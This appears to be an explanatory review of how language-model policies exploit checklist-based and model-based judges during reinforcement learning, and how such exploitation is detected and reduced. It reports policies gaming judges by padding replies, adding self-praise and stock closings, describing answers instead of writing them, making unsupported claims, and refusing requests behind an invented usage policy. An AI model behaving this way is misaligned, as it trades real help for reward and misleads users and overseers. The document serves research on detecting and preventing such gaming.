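The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Each bias had one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, for eight runs in all.

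Exploitation started gradually, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when it began, partly to test an agent that searches training logs for the same moment. They looked for the first step at which the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward (about a fifth of replies earned it) and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the highest-scoring replies. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The odds ratio in the table's last column measures whether the feature tended to accompany good replies early in training.

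| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

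After these points, the reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two runs (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), the policy never exploited the bonus, and the reward and the clean score stayed roughly in line throughout. The researchers think the features were too rare. A warm farewell seldom follows an instruction-following task, and few medical answers fit naturally into a rigid three-part structure.

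### Why does a policy find some biases sooner?

CHERRL's designers explain the different starting points by how closely each feature goes with good replies. They counted a reply as good if its clean score exceeded 0.5, and used the first 60 training steps to calculate

odds ratio = odds that a good reply has the feature / odds that a poor reply has it

Suppose 12% of good replies and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 0.12/0.88 for good replies and 0.20/0.80 for poor ones, giving a ratio of 0.55, similar to the table's values for self-praise. Training towards good replies tends to remove a feature with a low ratio before the policy can exploit it, but a feature with a ratio of 1 or more survives or spreads along with the good replies.

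In the six runs, lower odds ratios go with later exploitation. The rank correlation is −0.83, which for so few runs just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. In the researchers' own figures, the pattern did not hold when they changed the size of the bonus, although they report that it did. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than wording on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy exploited it more than 180 steps later. The odds ratio may well affect when exploitation begins, but something else must affect it too.

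The most likely candidate is how often the feature appears at all. An odds ratio of 1 is possible whether 30% of replies have the feature or only one in a thousand does, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges that compared its mathematics answers with the correct ones. Some of these judges accept junk in place of an answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 kinds of junk at chosen rates, then calculated for each

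exposure = how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

before starting reinforcement learning. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the junk with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in only six. In two further runs, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time, but the policy exploited "{" first because it produced it several times as often.

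This also fits the two CHERRL runs in which the policy didn't exploit the judge. The second judge rewards the planted feature almost every time it appears, so exposure depends almost entirely on how often the feature appears, and a rare feature receives too few bonuses to spread. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk because their policy wrote it unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 replies. Their result predicts which weakness a policy will exploit first, but not whether it will exploit any in an ordinary training run.

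Exposure predicts only which trick succeeds first. Once most responses in a group use that trick, its reward is no longer far above the group's average, and a trick that the judge accepts more often can replace it. In one run, the policy began to exploit a second trick ten steps after the first, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first.

Difficulty also mattered, as every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. Under GRPO, a trick gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight replies that the judge accepts, but only +0.58 if it is one of six accepted. This helps explain the pattern, because GRPO reinforces tricks most strongly where the policy can rarely earn the reward honestly. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, though, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

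### Why does format spread slowly?

In five of CHERRL's six exploited runs, the share of replies with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the starting point. The share with the three-part format, by contrast, took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The researchers suspected that the format was harder to write. They asked the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times and checked the replies with the corresponding bias judge. The policy succeeded every time with wording, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with format.

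The format's rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This favours the researchers' explanation over another possible one, that a fixed structure often breaks the user's own instructions, which VerInstruct tests, and so lowers the reply's clean score. If that were the reason, a larger bonus should have made the format spread faster. However, this evidence comes from a single type of format. On HealthBench, a larger bonus did help the policy find the wording bias sooner, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, compared with 91 at 0.5 and 133 at 0.3.

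### How much real ability does the policy lose?

CHERRL tested the trained policies without the planted bonus. It used the HealthBench test for policies trained on HealthBench, and IFBench, another test of following instructions, for those trained on VerInstruct.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With wording bias | 44.4 | 27.3 |
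| With tone bias | 43.2 | not exploited |
| With format bias | not exploited | 27.3 |
| With self-praise bias | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests, even though it was the last bias the policies learned to exploit. On HealthBench, it left the policy 11.3 points below the one trained on the clean score and 6.7 below the starting model. The other two biases there removed most of the gain from training but didn't make the policy worse than the starting model. Self-praise may have done more damage because it accompanied poor replies from the start, so rewarding it also rewarded whatever else those replies had in common, but this is a guess from two runs. All of these results come from one 4-billion-parameter policy, with a single run for most settings.

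A general chat test could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of replies, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean score. The researchers suggest that the comparing model may favor some of the same features.

What a policy learns from a judge's errors doesn't always carry over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with different judges. When a judge credited a wrong fact, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question. On training questions, judges credited their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The form of an answer carried over much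 more easily. In all eight runs that tested a judge that rewarded length, the policy gave longer answers to new questions. CHERRL's phrases, closings and structures are also matters of form, as is the habit of mentioning many topics in a medical reply.

When a judge wrongly rejects correct answers, the effect can also spread to questions outside the training set. One of Yue and Vance's experiments used 750 training questions. The policy correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy was tested on former-state capitals that it had known and that weren't in the training set, and it said "I don't know" to 98% of them. It hadn't forgotten them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

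## Can a policy cheat when the judge answers correctly?

Yes, because even a judge that makes no mistakes answers only the questions on the checklist, so a policy can earn a high reward by satisfying those questions and neglecting everything else. Similarly, QA-LIGN's formula would reward bad first drafts even with a perfect judge.

Suppose a user writes, "I dropped my phone in the sink. What should I do?" The short reply says to switch the phone off, wipe it and leave it somewhere airy for two days before charging it. The long reply gives the same advice and adds nine paragraphs on topics such as SIM cards, repair shops and warranties. One of those paragraphs recommends using a hairdryer on its hottest setting, which can damage the phone. The judge answers all six questions correctly.

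| Question | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say to switch the phone off? | 3 | yes | yes |
| Does it say to let the phone dry before charging it? | 2 | yes | yes |
| Does it say to take out the SIM card? | 2 | no | yes |
| Does it suggest a repair shop if the phone won't start? | 1 | no | yes |
| Does it mention that many warranties exclude water damage? | 1 | no | yes |
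| Is the advice free of errors? | 1 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The long reply loses one point for the hairdryer and gains four for the extra topics. The short reply would win only if the question about errors had a weight above 4, or about 31% of the total. Even then, the policy could lose those points only once, so further false statements would not lower the score, while each new topic might still raise it.

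### The same judges with and without the checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result from a medical run in which GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the study's two training judges, supplied the reward. The study's panel of three reference models compared the trained model's replies to 500 prompts with the original model's, once with the checklist and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

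Judging with the checklist and judging without it both produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. The trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 of these (70%), while the reverse happened on eight.

When they judged without the checklist, the three models also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
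| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, in replies that had grown to nearly three times their original length.

A better training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. According to ratings by GPT-5.4, one member of the panel, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 points when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

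The effect was also milder on HealthBench's medical conversations, where replies became 1.7 times as long and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The judges without a checklist still preferred the original model, but on just 57% of the prompts where both methods gave a clear result. The Scale AI team links the milder effect to HealthBench's more balanced questions. That balance can't explain the ratings from judges without a checklist, because they never saw HealthBench's questions and the policy never trained on them. The smaller growth in length is a more likely reason.

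### Do judges without a checklist just prefer short answers?

Judges without a checklist have their own biases, and the instructions in this experiment encouraged one toward shorter responses. The prompt instructed the judges to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 1 for five or more. A response three times as long, with the same share of false claims, would therefore score lower.

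This may explain part of the drop in factual correctness. As training went on, replies to the same prompt that satisfied more of the questions about content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy may have written more sentences without making more errors per sentence. A patient who reads the whole reply still sees more false claims.

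Judges without a checklist can also contradict one another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on checklists in four fields and had two judges compare its replies with the untrained model's. The table shows how often the *untrained* model won, excluding ties and comparisons where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the replies.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
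|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges reached almost opposite verdicts on the same science answers, so an overall preference is not a neutral measure of quality. Both judges nearly always preferred the trained model in writing, which suggests that checklist training does not make answers worse in every field.

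The evidence of real harm is strongest in medicine, where it includes more than overall preferences. HealthBench has questions, agreed among physicians, about whether a reply makes the right decision for the particular user, such as whether it clearly states an emergency referral. The researchers kept these questions out of training. After training, the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's ordinary questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1.

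One test prompt was "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' questions for that case, one of which was whether the reply avoided burying the referral in text. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, because halving the response limit during training made replies 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still answered the physicians' questions to produce these scores. Its agreement with physicians on those questions was 0.62 F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Individual verdicts may therefore be wrong, but a 28-point fall is hard to attribute to judge error.

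### Why do longer replies earn more?

The Scale AI team suspects that the balance of the questions is the cause. They had a language model sort 12,956 questions from 500 checklists by what the judge has to check. Questions about whether something is present made up 90.2% of the total weight, and questions about whether something is absent or whether the content is true made up 8.6%. The rest fit neither group. The last two columns show the share of questions that the replies satisfied.

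| What the question checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence questions** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
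| Content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence and truth questions** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The biggest gain was on questions about safety disclaimers, which a policy can often satisfy by telling the user to see a doctor in every reply. Stating specific facts takes more knowledge, and the policy improved much less at it. The small decline in the last row comes entirely from questions about unwanted content, since the policy did slightly better on questions about correctness.

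The imbalance is hard to avoid because virtues are easier to list than faults. Someone who knows about phones can quickly write down the five or six things a reply about a wet phone should mention. But to penalize each possible mistake, such as recommending a hairdryer, an oven or a microwave, the question writer would have to anticipate it before seeing the policy's replies. A general question such as "Is the advice free of errors?" covers all of them, but a reply with several errors loses no more points on it than a reply with one.

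The team acknowledges that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among replies to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence questions tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), while satisfying more absence and truth questions had no relationship with length. Presence scores and length both rose during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that the questions caused the padding.

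*Eat Your Precision* is a more direct test because it changed the questions and repeated the training. It used the same starting model and medical prompts, but a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained and original models without a checklist.

| Checklist used in training | Wins against the original, medical test set | Wins against the original, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
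| Ordinary | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on absence questions | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general questions added | 4.3% | 18.5% |

One added question asked whether every part of the response was necessary, and the other asked whether every claim was correct. Neither change brought the trained model anywhere near the original. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, that the weights are merely out of proportion. However, a language model chose the new weights and may have raised them too little. Long medical replies may also nearly always contain some padding or error, in which case a general question would get the same "no" for every reply and have no effect on training.

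The designers describe the problem as recall without precision. Recall is the weighted share of the checklist that a reply covers, and precision is the share of the reply's sentences that are both necessary and correct. With the ordinary checklist, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7% while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. An ordinary checklist score measures only recall, even if the checklist includes an occasional question about errors.

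Their published examples illustrate low precision. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", then started again, repeating much of its advice about the same drugs. In a physics problem, it correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero, before returning to 2π.

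*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the rival explanation that adding up the answers lets easy points replace important ones. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore omit the most important advice, mention one extra item and still earn a higher reward.

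Training on the same questions in all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' questions, so missing questions can't be the whole cause. They probably account for some of the remaining loss, because the policy still wrote long answers and no question penalized length.

### Overviews instead of answers

Besides padding its answer, a policy can describe the answer instead of writing it. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response in this way. For instance, a user might ask for a wedding toast and get "This toast opens with a story from the couple's school days, thanks both families and ends with a wish for the future." A judge could fairly answer yes if asked whether the text mentions the couple's school days and thanks both families, even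 though the user didn't get a toast.

The designers responded by adding one *universal requirement* to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It says that the response must address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and in a tone that suits the situation. They took the idea partly from Sun and colleagues, who had encountered a similar problem in 2023 and added three fixed instructions to their reward model.

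Every checklist in the main experiments included the requirement, so the results don't show how much it helped. The requirement also combines two demands in one question, although the designers wanted each question to cover one thing. General questions had a weak effect in *Eat Your Precision*, which is another reason for caution. However, the policy in that paper was trained with GRPO and could keep finding new ways to earn points, while this one was trained with DPO on a fixed set of response pairs.

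A checklist can also reward the wrong task. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". Questions based only on those words reward beginner vocabulary lists, even if the context shows that the user needs something else. Training on these rewards then teaches the policy to ignore the context.

### What if the honest answer is that nobody can say?

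Users sometimes request a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. An honest reply has to explain this, but a checklist written by a model may still test for the conclusion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks of this kind, each with a small set of documents and a list of the claims that can and can't be made from them.

In one task, the user demands a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials, so they support no figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point checklist that allowed partial credit. It gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty and 20 for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials means no probability. The mistake was in the checklist, which the judge followed when it gave 100 points to an answer of 0.0% and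 36 to the honest answer.

The main experiment repeats this process for checklists from eleven models. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads each checklist and writes the answer that should score highest, regardless of honesty. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against the list of permitted claims. A checklist counts as exploited if the attacker's answer makes unsupported claims or breaks another honesty requirement, yet scores at least as high as the honest answer.

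On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% of the checklists written by Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Qin and colleagues chose these tasks because the checklists of at least two of three earlier models had failed on them, so high rates were expected. But on the same tasks, the attacker exploited a generic instruction to reward decisive, well-cited answers and penalise hedging only 64% of the time, less often than it exploited the checklists of seven of the eleven models. The researchers suggest that the attacker can learn from specific questions which unsupported claim to make.

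Failures also depended on why the task was impossible. With checklists from three Claude models, the attacker succeeded on 52% to 60% of tasks with too little evidence but on none of those with a false premise. Asking the checklist writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the attacker's success rate on the hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the second change could be chance.

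Checklists built directly from the list of permitted claims had no failures on the 45 hard tasks. This suggests that the tasks don't cause the failures, but the result is partly circular because Opus 5 used the same list to check the answers. The absolute exploitation rate also depends heavily on the checking model. For one fixed set of 45 answers, it was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

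Qin and colleagues also ran a test without an attacker, because a policy in training doesn't read the checklist or set out to be dishonest. Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the checklist, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. On 13 tasks, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was honest on all 13. This light selection pressure reduced the share of dishonest answers to 28%, from 44% for answers picked at random.

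The researchers didn't train a policy, and reinforcement learning applies much more optimization pressure than picking the best of five answers. Training could go wrong on tasks like the other five, where none of Sonnet's answers was honest, because GRPO would reinforce whichever dishonest answer scored best.

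## How can exploitation be detected during training?

A developer can't tell from the training reward when to stop, because exploitation raises it just as real improvement does. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training reward peaked at or near the last check. In the two runs with the weaker judge, the reference panel's score had already peaked and begun to fall.

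Exploitation can begin at very different times in repeated runs of the same set-up, so developers can't rely on stopping at a step chosen in advance. Wang trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters four times against the same 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's rejection rate for wrong solutions had halved by steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs, but not by step 150 in the fourth. Zhou trained a Gemma policy five times, and it exploited the judge in only three runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports similar variation in programming tasks, where the initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking would take over. Its simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely starting points. This helps developers choose between training plans, but they still have to check the actual run.

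### A second judge

One way to detect exploitation is to have a stronger judge periodically score some of the policy's responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their policies every 20 steps on prompts from outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions about the same responses, but only GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it for periodic tests but not for every training response. In one medical run, Claude's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising.

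The directions of the two curves are more informative than the distance between them, which may only reflect that one judge is stricter. Suppose both judges credit 90% of satisfied questions, but the training judge also credits 30% of unsatisfied ones and the reference judge only 10%. After step 200, the policy learns a trick that raises the training judge's false positive rate from 30% to 60%, and its responses get slightly worse. The last column shows the case where the trick also raises the reference judge's false positive rate, from 10% to 30%.

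| Step | Questions satisfied | Training judge, no trick | Training judge, trick | Reference judge, not fooled | Reference judge, partly fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

As long as a judge's error rates stay the same, its score rises and falls with the share of questions that responses actually satisfy. A lenient judge gives higher scores than a strict one, but their scores rise and fall at the same training steps. So if one judge's score rises while the other's falls, at least one judge's error rates have probably changed.

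Yang and colleagues go further and argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't create such a divergence. That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but not of one that affects only some questions. For example, a reference judge might answer style questions correctly but guess on factual ones. If the policy became more factually accurate but wrote less elegantly, this judge's score would fall even if the responses had improved overall.

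Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors could also change as the policy changes. For instance, it might score a new style too low. They therefore also looked at the responses. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the view that the policy was exploiting the training judge.

The last column of the table shows a more dangerous case, in which both curves rise while quality falls. Zhou trained a policy on school mathematics problems to satisfy three judges from different model families at once. A fourth, larger judge that had no part in the reward accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards, although the policy was no more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, and these policies earned high scores from the reference judge by refusing requests and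 inventing a usage policy to justify the refusal. The training judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have been unusually likely to share its weaknesses.

Wang found that exploits carried over less from one judge to another. A Llama judge re-scored wrong solutions that had fooled Qwen judges. Its rejection rate was 7% to 36% lower than at the start of training for policies trained against the two larger Qwen judges, but barely fell for those trained against the smallest. A reference judge from another model family may therefore be better at detecting exploitation of a weak judge than of a strong one.

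Including some test prompts with known answers gives a more reliable check. Zhou hid the answer key from the judge and compared the judge's acceptance rate with the policy's real accuracy. Where no key exists, the judge can write its own answer before assessing the policy's. In Zhou's experiments, a judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while a judge that first wrote its own answer accepted 1.2%. Both methods need questions with a single correct answer, so neither works for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

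Even with a correct answer key, checking only randomly sampled responses, the kind the policy writes during training, can mislead the developer. Two of Wang's policies mostly became more consistent rather than better at mathematics. After 50 training steps, their accuracy on new problems rose by 13 and 23 percentage points when solutions were sampled randomly, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, which could be chance, when each policy always chose its most probable next word.

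A second judge that answers the same questions also can't find what the checklist leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close, but when the panel judged without the checklist, it mostly preferred the original model. A developer therefore also needs to run some comparisons without the checklist.

### The policy's own probabilities

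Using a panel of strong judges at every check is expensive, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also introduces the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the checklist.

At each check, the policy receives the checklist along with each of 300 prompts and writes ten responses per prompt. The program then calculates how probable the policy finds each of these responses with the checklist in view and without it:

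gap = average of [ℓ(response, given the prompt) − ℓ(response, given the prompt and checklist)]

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the response's tokens. The gap is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write such responses without seeing the checklist.

Suppose a response has four tokens. With the checklist, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so ℓ is −0.458. Without it, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so ℓ is −0.805. The gap is −0.805 − (−0.458), or −0.347. If training raises the first token's probability without the checklist from 0.4 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks to −0.173.

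In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These high correlations are limited evidence, because any two measures that rise together for the first half of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this happened in the middle of training, and the gap then levelled off or widened again, while with GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing to the end.

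The researchers also compared policies of three sizes, all trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Policy's parameters | Gap peaks at step | Panel's score peaks at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Choosing the version of the policy at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the version with the highest training reward. The gap was the better guide, but by this measure training for too long did little harm. The researchers ran each setting only once and located the peaks after the runs had ended. During training, a developer would have to wait for several more checks to know whether a dip was noise.

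The gap could also close because the checklist-guided responses got worse and so became more like the ordinary ones. The panel scored checklist-guided responses throughout the two runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above those of the policy's ordinary responses. Longer responses don't explain the results either, since responses grew most in the GPT-4o-mini runs, where the gap stopped closing.

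Generating 3,000 responses per check takes some computing time but requires no outside judge. However, the gap treats checklist-guided behaviour as the goal, so it misses the same problems as the checklist. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept closing even though the panel preferred the original model. It might also miss a trick that the policy uses whether or not it sees the checklist. If every response ended in "feel free to ask", that ending would be about equally probable in both cases and would hardly affect the gap. The gap also cannot identify which questions the policy is exploiting. For that, a developer needs judges' answers to individual questions, as in the exploitation rate.

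### An agent that reads the training log

The third check is to search the training log for changes in how the policy writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents a detection agent for this, a language model with tools for reading samples and running Python code. The paper tests the agent on CHERRL, the environment in which the researchers planted known biases in the reward. The agent has access only to the prompts, responses, checklists and overall rewards from each step, not to the part of the reward that comes from the planted bias.

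The agent first compares responses from early and late in training and looks for a feature that might be earning reward. It then counts how often the feature appears at several steps in between, finds the stretch where it becomes common and examines that stretch more closely. It either reports the step where exploitation began, with supporting evidence, or ends without an alert. In one trace from HealthBench, the agent found that late responses often closed with "feel free", counted the phrase at different steps and reported that exploitation began at step 91, which matched the reference step.

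The researchers compared the agent with two simpler approaches. One was the coding tool Claude Code, running the same model as the agent, Qwen3.5-plus. The other was a monitor that read three responses from each of 16 steps, along with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately. The reference column gives the step at which exploitation began according to the researchers' rule, with the range across thresholds in brackets.

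| Task and planted bias | Reference step | Detection agent | Claude Code | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | no alert |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | no alert |
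| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Total distance from reference | | 120 | 198 | 217 over three runs |

The agent found exploitation in all six runs. Its error totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where the feature spread so slowly that the starting point is unclear. The total error was only 11 steps when measured from the edge of each reference range.

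The step-by-step monitor and a second version that was also given the rewards each missed three of the six runs. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single response, and only a comparison over time shows that the policy has started adding it everywhere. But the monitor used only about 0.1 million tokens per run, against 1.7 million for the agent, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of comparing steps from that of reading more. The agent cost about five cents per run, so cost is hardly a reason to prefer the monitor.

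The agent can find roughly the right step but misidentify the cause. In the HealthBench tone run, it was only seven steps off, but it labelled the problem "meta_commentary_padding" when the policy was exploiting a bonus for warm endings. A version running on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, came within one step in the HealthBench self-praise run but labelled the problem "format_template". A developer who trusted these labels might fix the wrong part of the reward.

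The test was also easier than real use. Each run contained one planted bias, and the policy exploited it every time, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The researchers left out two CHERRL runs in which the policy never exploited the bias. The agent also worked on finished logs, where late responses showed the trick most clearly. During training, a developer would have to run the agent repeatedly on an incomplete log, and the test doesn't show how soon after exploitation starts the agent would raise an alert. Natural exploitation may also leave less obvious traces. When a medical policy earns credit by almost satisfying many different questions, there is no single phrase for the agent to count. Its responses do get longer, but that can also happen when a policy improves.

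## What reduces exploitation, and by how much?

A developer who detects exploitation can stop training and keep the version of the policy that the reference judge scored highest. This adds little work beyond the periodic checks, so other remedies should be compared with it. Stronger judges, panels and exact program checks remove some of the errors a policy could exploit, but it can still exploit any that remain. Researchers have therefore tried changing which questions count, how the judge reaches its answers and how the questions are written.

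### Dropping questions at random

If the checklist never changes, a trick that satisfies a question earns the same reward at every training step. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of the questions from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The judge still answers the whole checklist in one call and the program ignores the answers to the removed questions, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

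The program must drop the same questions for every response to a prompt, because GRPO compares those responses with one another. Suppose it drops three questions at random from a six-question checklist, and responses A and B satisfy the same three of the six. Their scores always tie if the same questions are dropped for both, but differ 59% of the time if the questions are chosen separately for each response, and GRPO would then favour one by chance. If A also satisfied a fourth question, B would outscore it 13% of the time with separate selections and never with a shared one.

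It is less clear why dropout should reduce exploitation. Averaged over many selections, it shrinks the influence of every question by the same proportion, which GRPO's rescaling largely cancels. What it adds is noise. Before that rescaling, the variance of the noise in a response's advantage is roughly

variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where f is the share of questions dropped, wₖ is the weight of question k and δₖ is the response's score on it minus the group's average. Suppose f is 0.5. If a response leads its group by 4 points because of a single question, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If it leads by 1 point on each of four questions, the standard deviation is only 1. Training should therefore learn a trick aimed at one heavily weighted question more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning,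 dropout should do less against a policy that almost satisfies many different questions.

Randomly dropping questions works less well when some are near-duplicates. For example, a checklist might ask both "Does the reply use clear headings?" and "Is the reply divided into sections?" If each question is dropped independently half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one still rewards the same template. *Block Dropout* groups similarly worded questions before training and drops each group together, so both disappear half the time.

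In the medical run without dropout, the two judges' scores diverged after about step 240. The 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table compares average reference scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600. ResearchQA tests the policies trained on science prompts.

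| Policy's parameters | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
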